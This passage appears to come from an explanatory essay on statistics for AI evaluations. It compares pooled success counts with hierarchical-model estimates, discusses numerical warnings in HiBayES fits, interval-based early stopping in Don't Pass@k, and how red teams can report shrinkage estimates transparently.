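Adding up the single-task counts in the trial gives 150 successes in 385 (39.0%) for the group with language models and 129 in 380 (33.9%) for the other group, a ratio of 1.15. Pipetting and cell culture account for 78% of those successes, and most participants succeeded at these tasks anyway, which left less room for improvement. The hierarchical model instead estimates the effect on a typical new task, which it puts at 1.42. The table doesn't show how the estimate gets from 1.15 to 1.42, but Hong and colleagues have published their code, so a specialist can find out.

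The calculation can also fail. When Pilditch used HiBayES methods to compare rankings before and after early stopping, 7,982 of 8,000 draws in one model produced a numerical warning. Pilditch considers this model's estimates unreliable and relies on a second model that ran without problems. A reader who saw only the estimates and intervals would not know about the warnings. Luettgau and colleagues intend their software for people who have already explored their data and understand the model they want to fit. The shrinkage formula does not fail this way, but its estimates can still be wrong if the pooled rate or the strength is wrong.

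*Don't Pass@k* has a simpler way to stop early. It computes the estimate and interval from formulas, with no hierarchy, and keeps sampling until the interval reaches a chosen width. It declares one model better only when the two intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than a test with a 5% error rate, because 95% intervals of equal width for two equally good models would fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time. Longjohn and colleagues use 83.4% intervals instead, which brings the error rate to about 5%.

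Arawjo chose non-Bayesian methods overall for evalstats, but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for the Bayesian approach. He thinks the choice between the two matters less than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty.

A red team that uses a hierarchical model can keep much of the simpler formula's transparency by publishing each cell's counts, raw rate and shrunken estimate from the two-line formula next to the model's estimate. If the two estimates differ by more than a few percentage points, the team should explain why. In the example with five successes in five attempts, the table would show a raw rate of 100%, a shrunken estimate of 24% and a model estimate of 44%. The two estimates differ because fitting the model to these results changed the estimate of how much categories differ.
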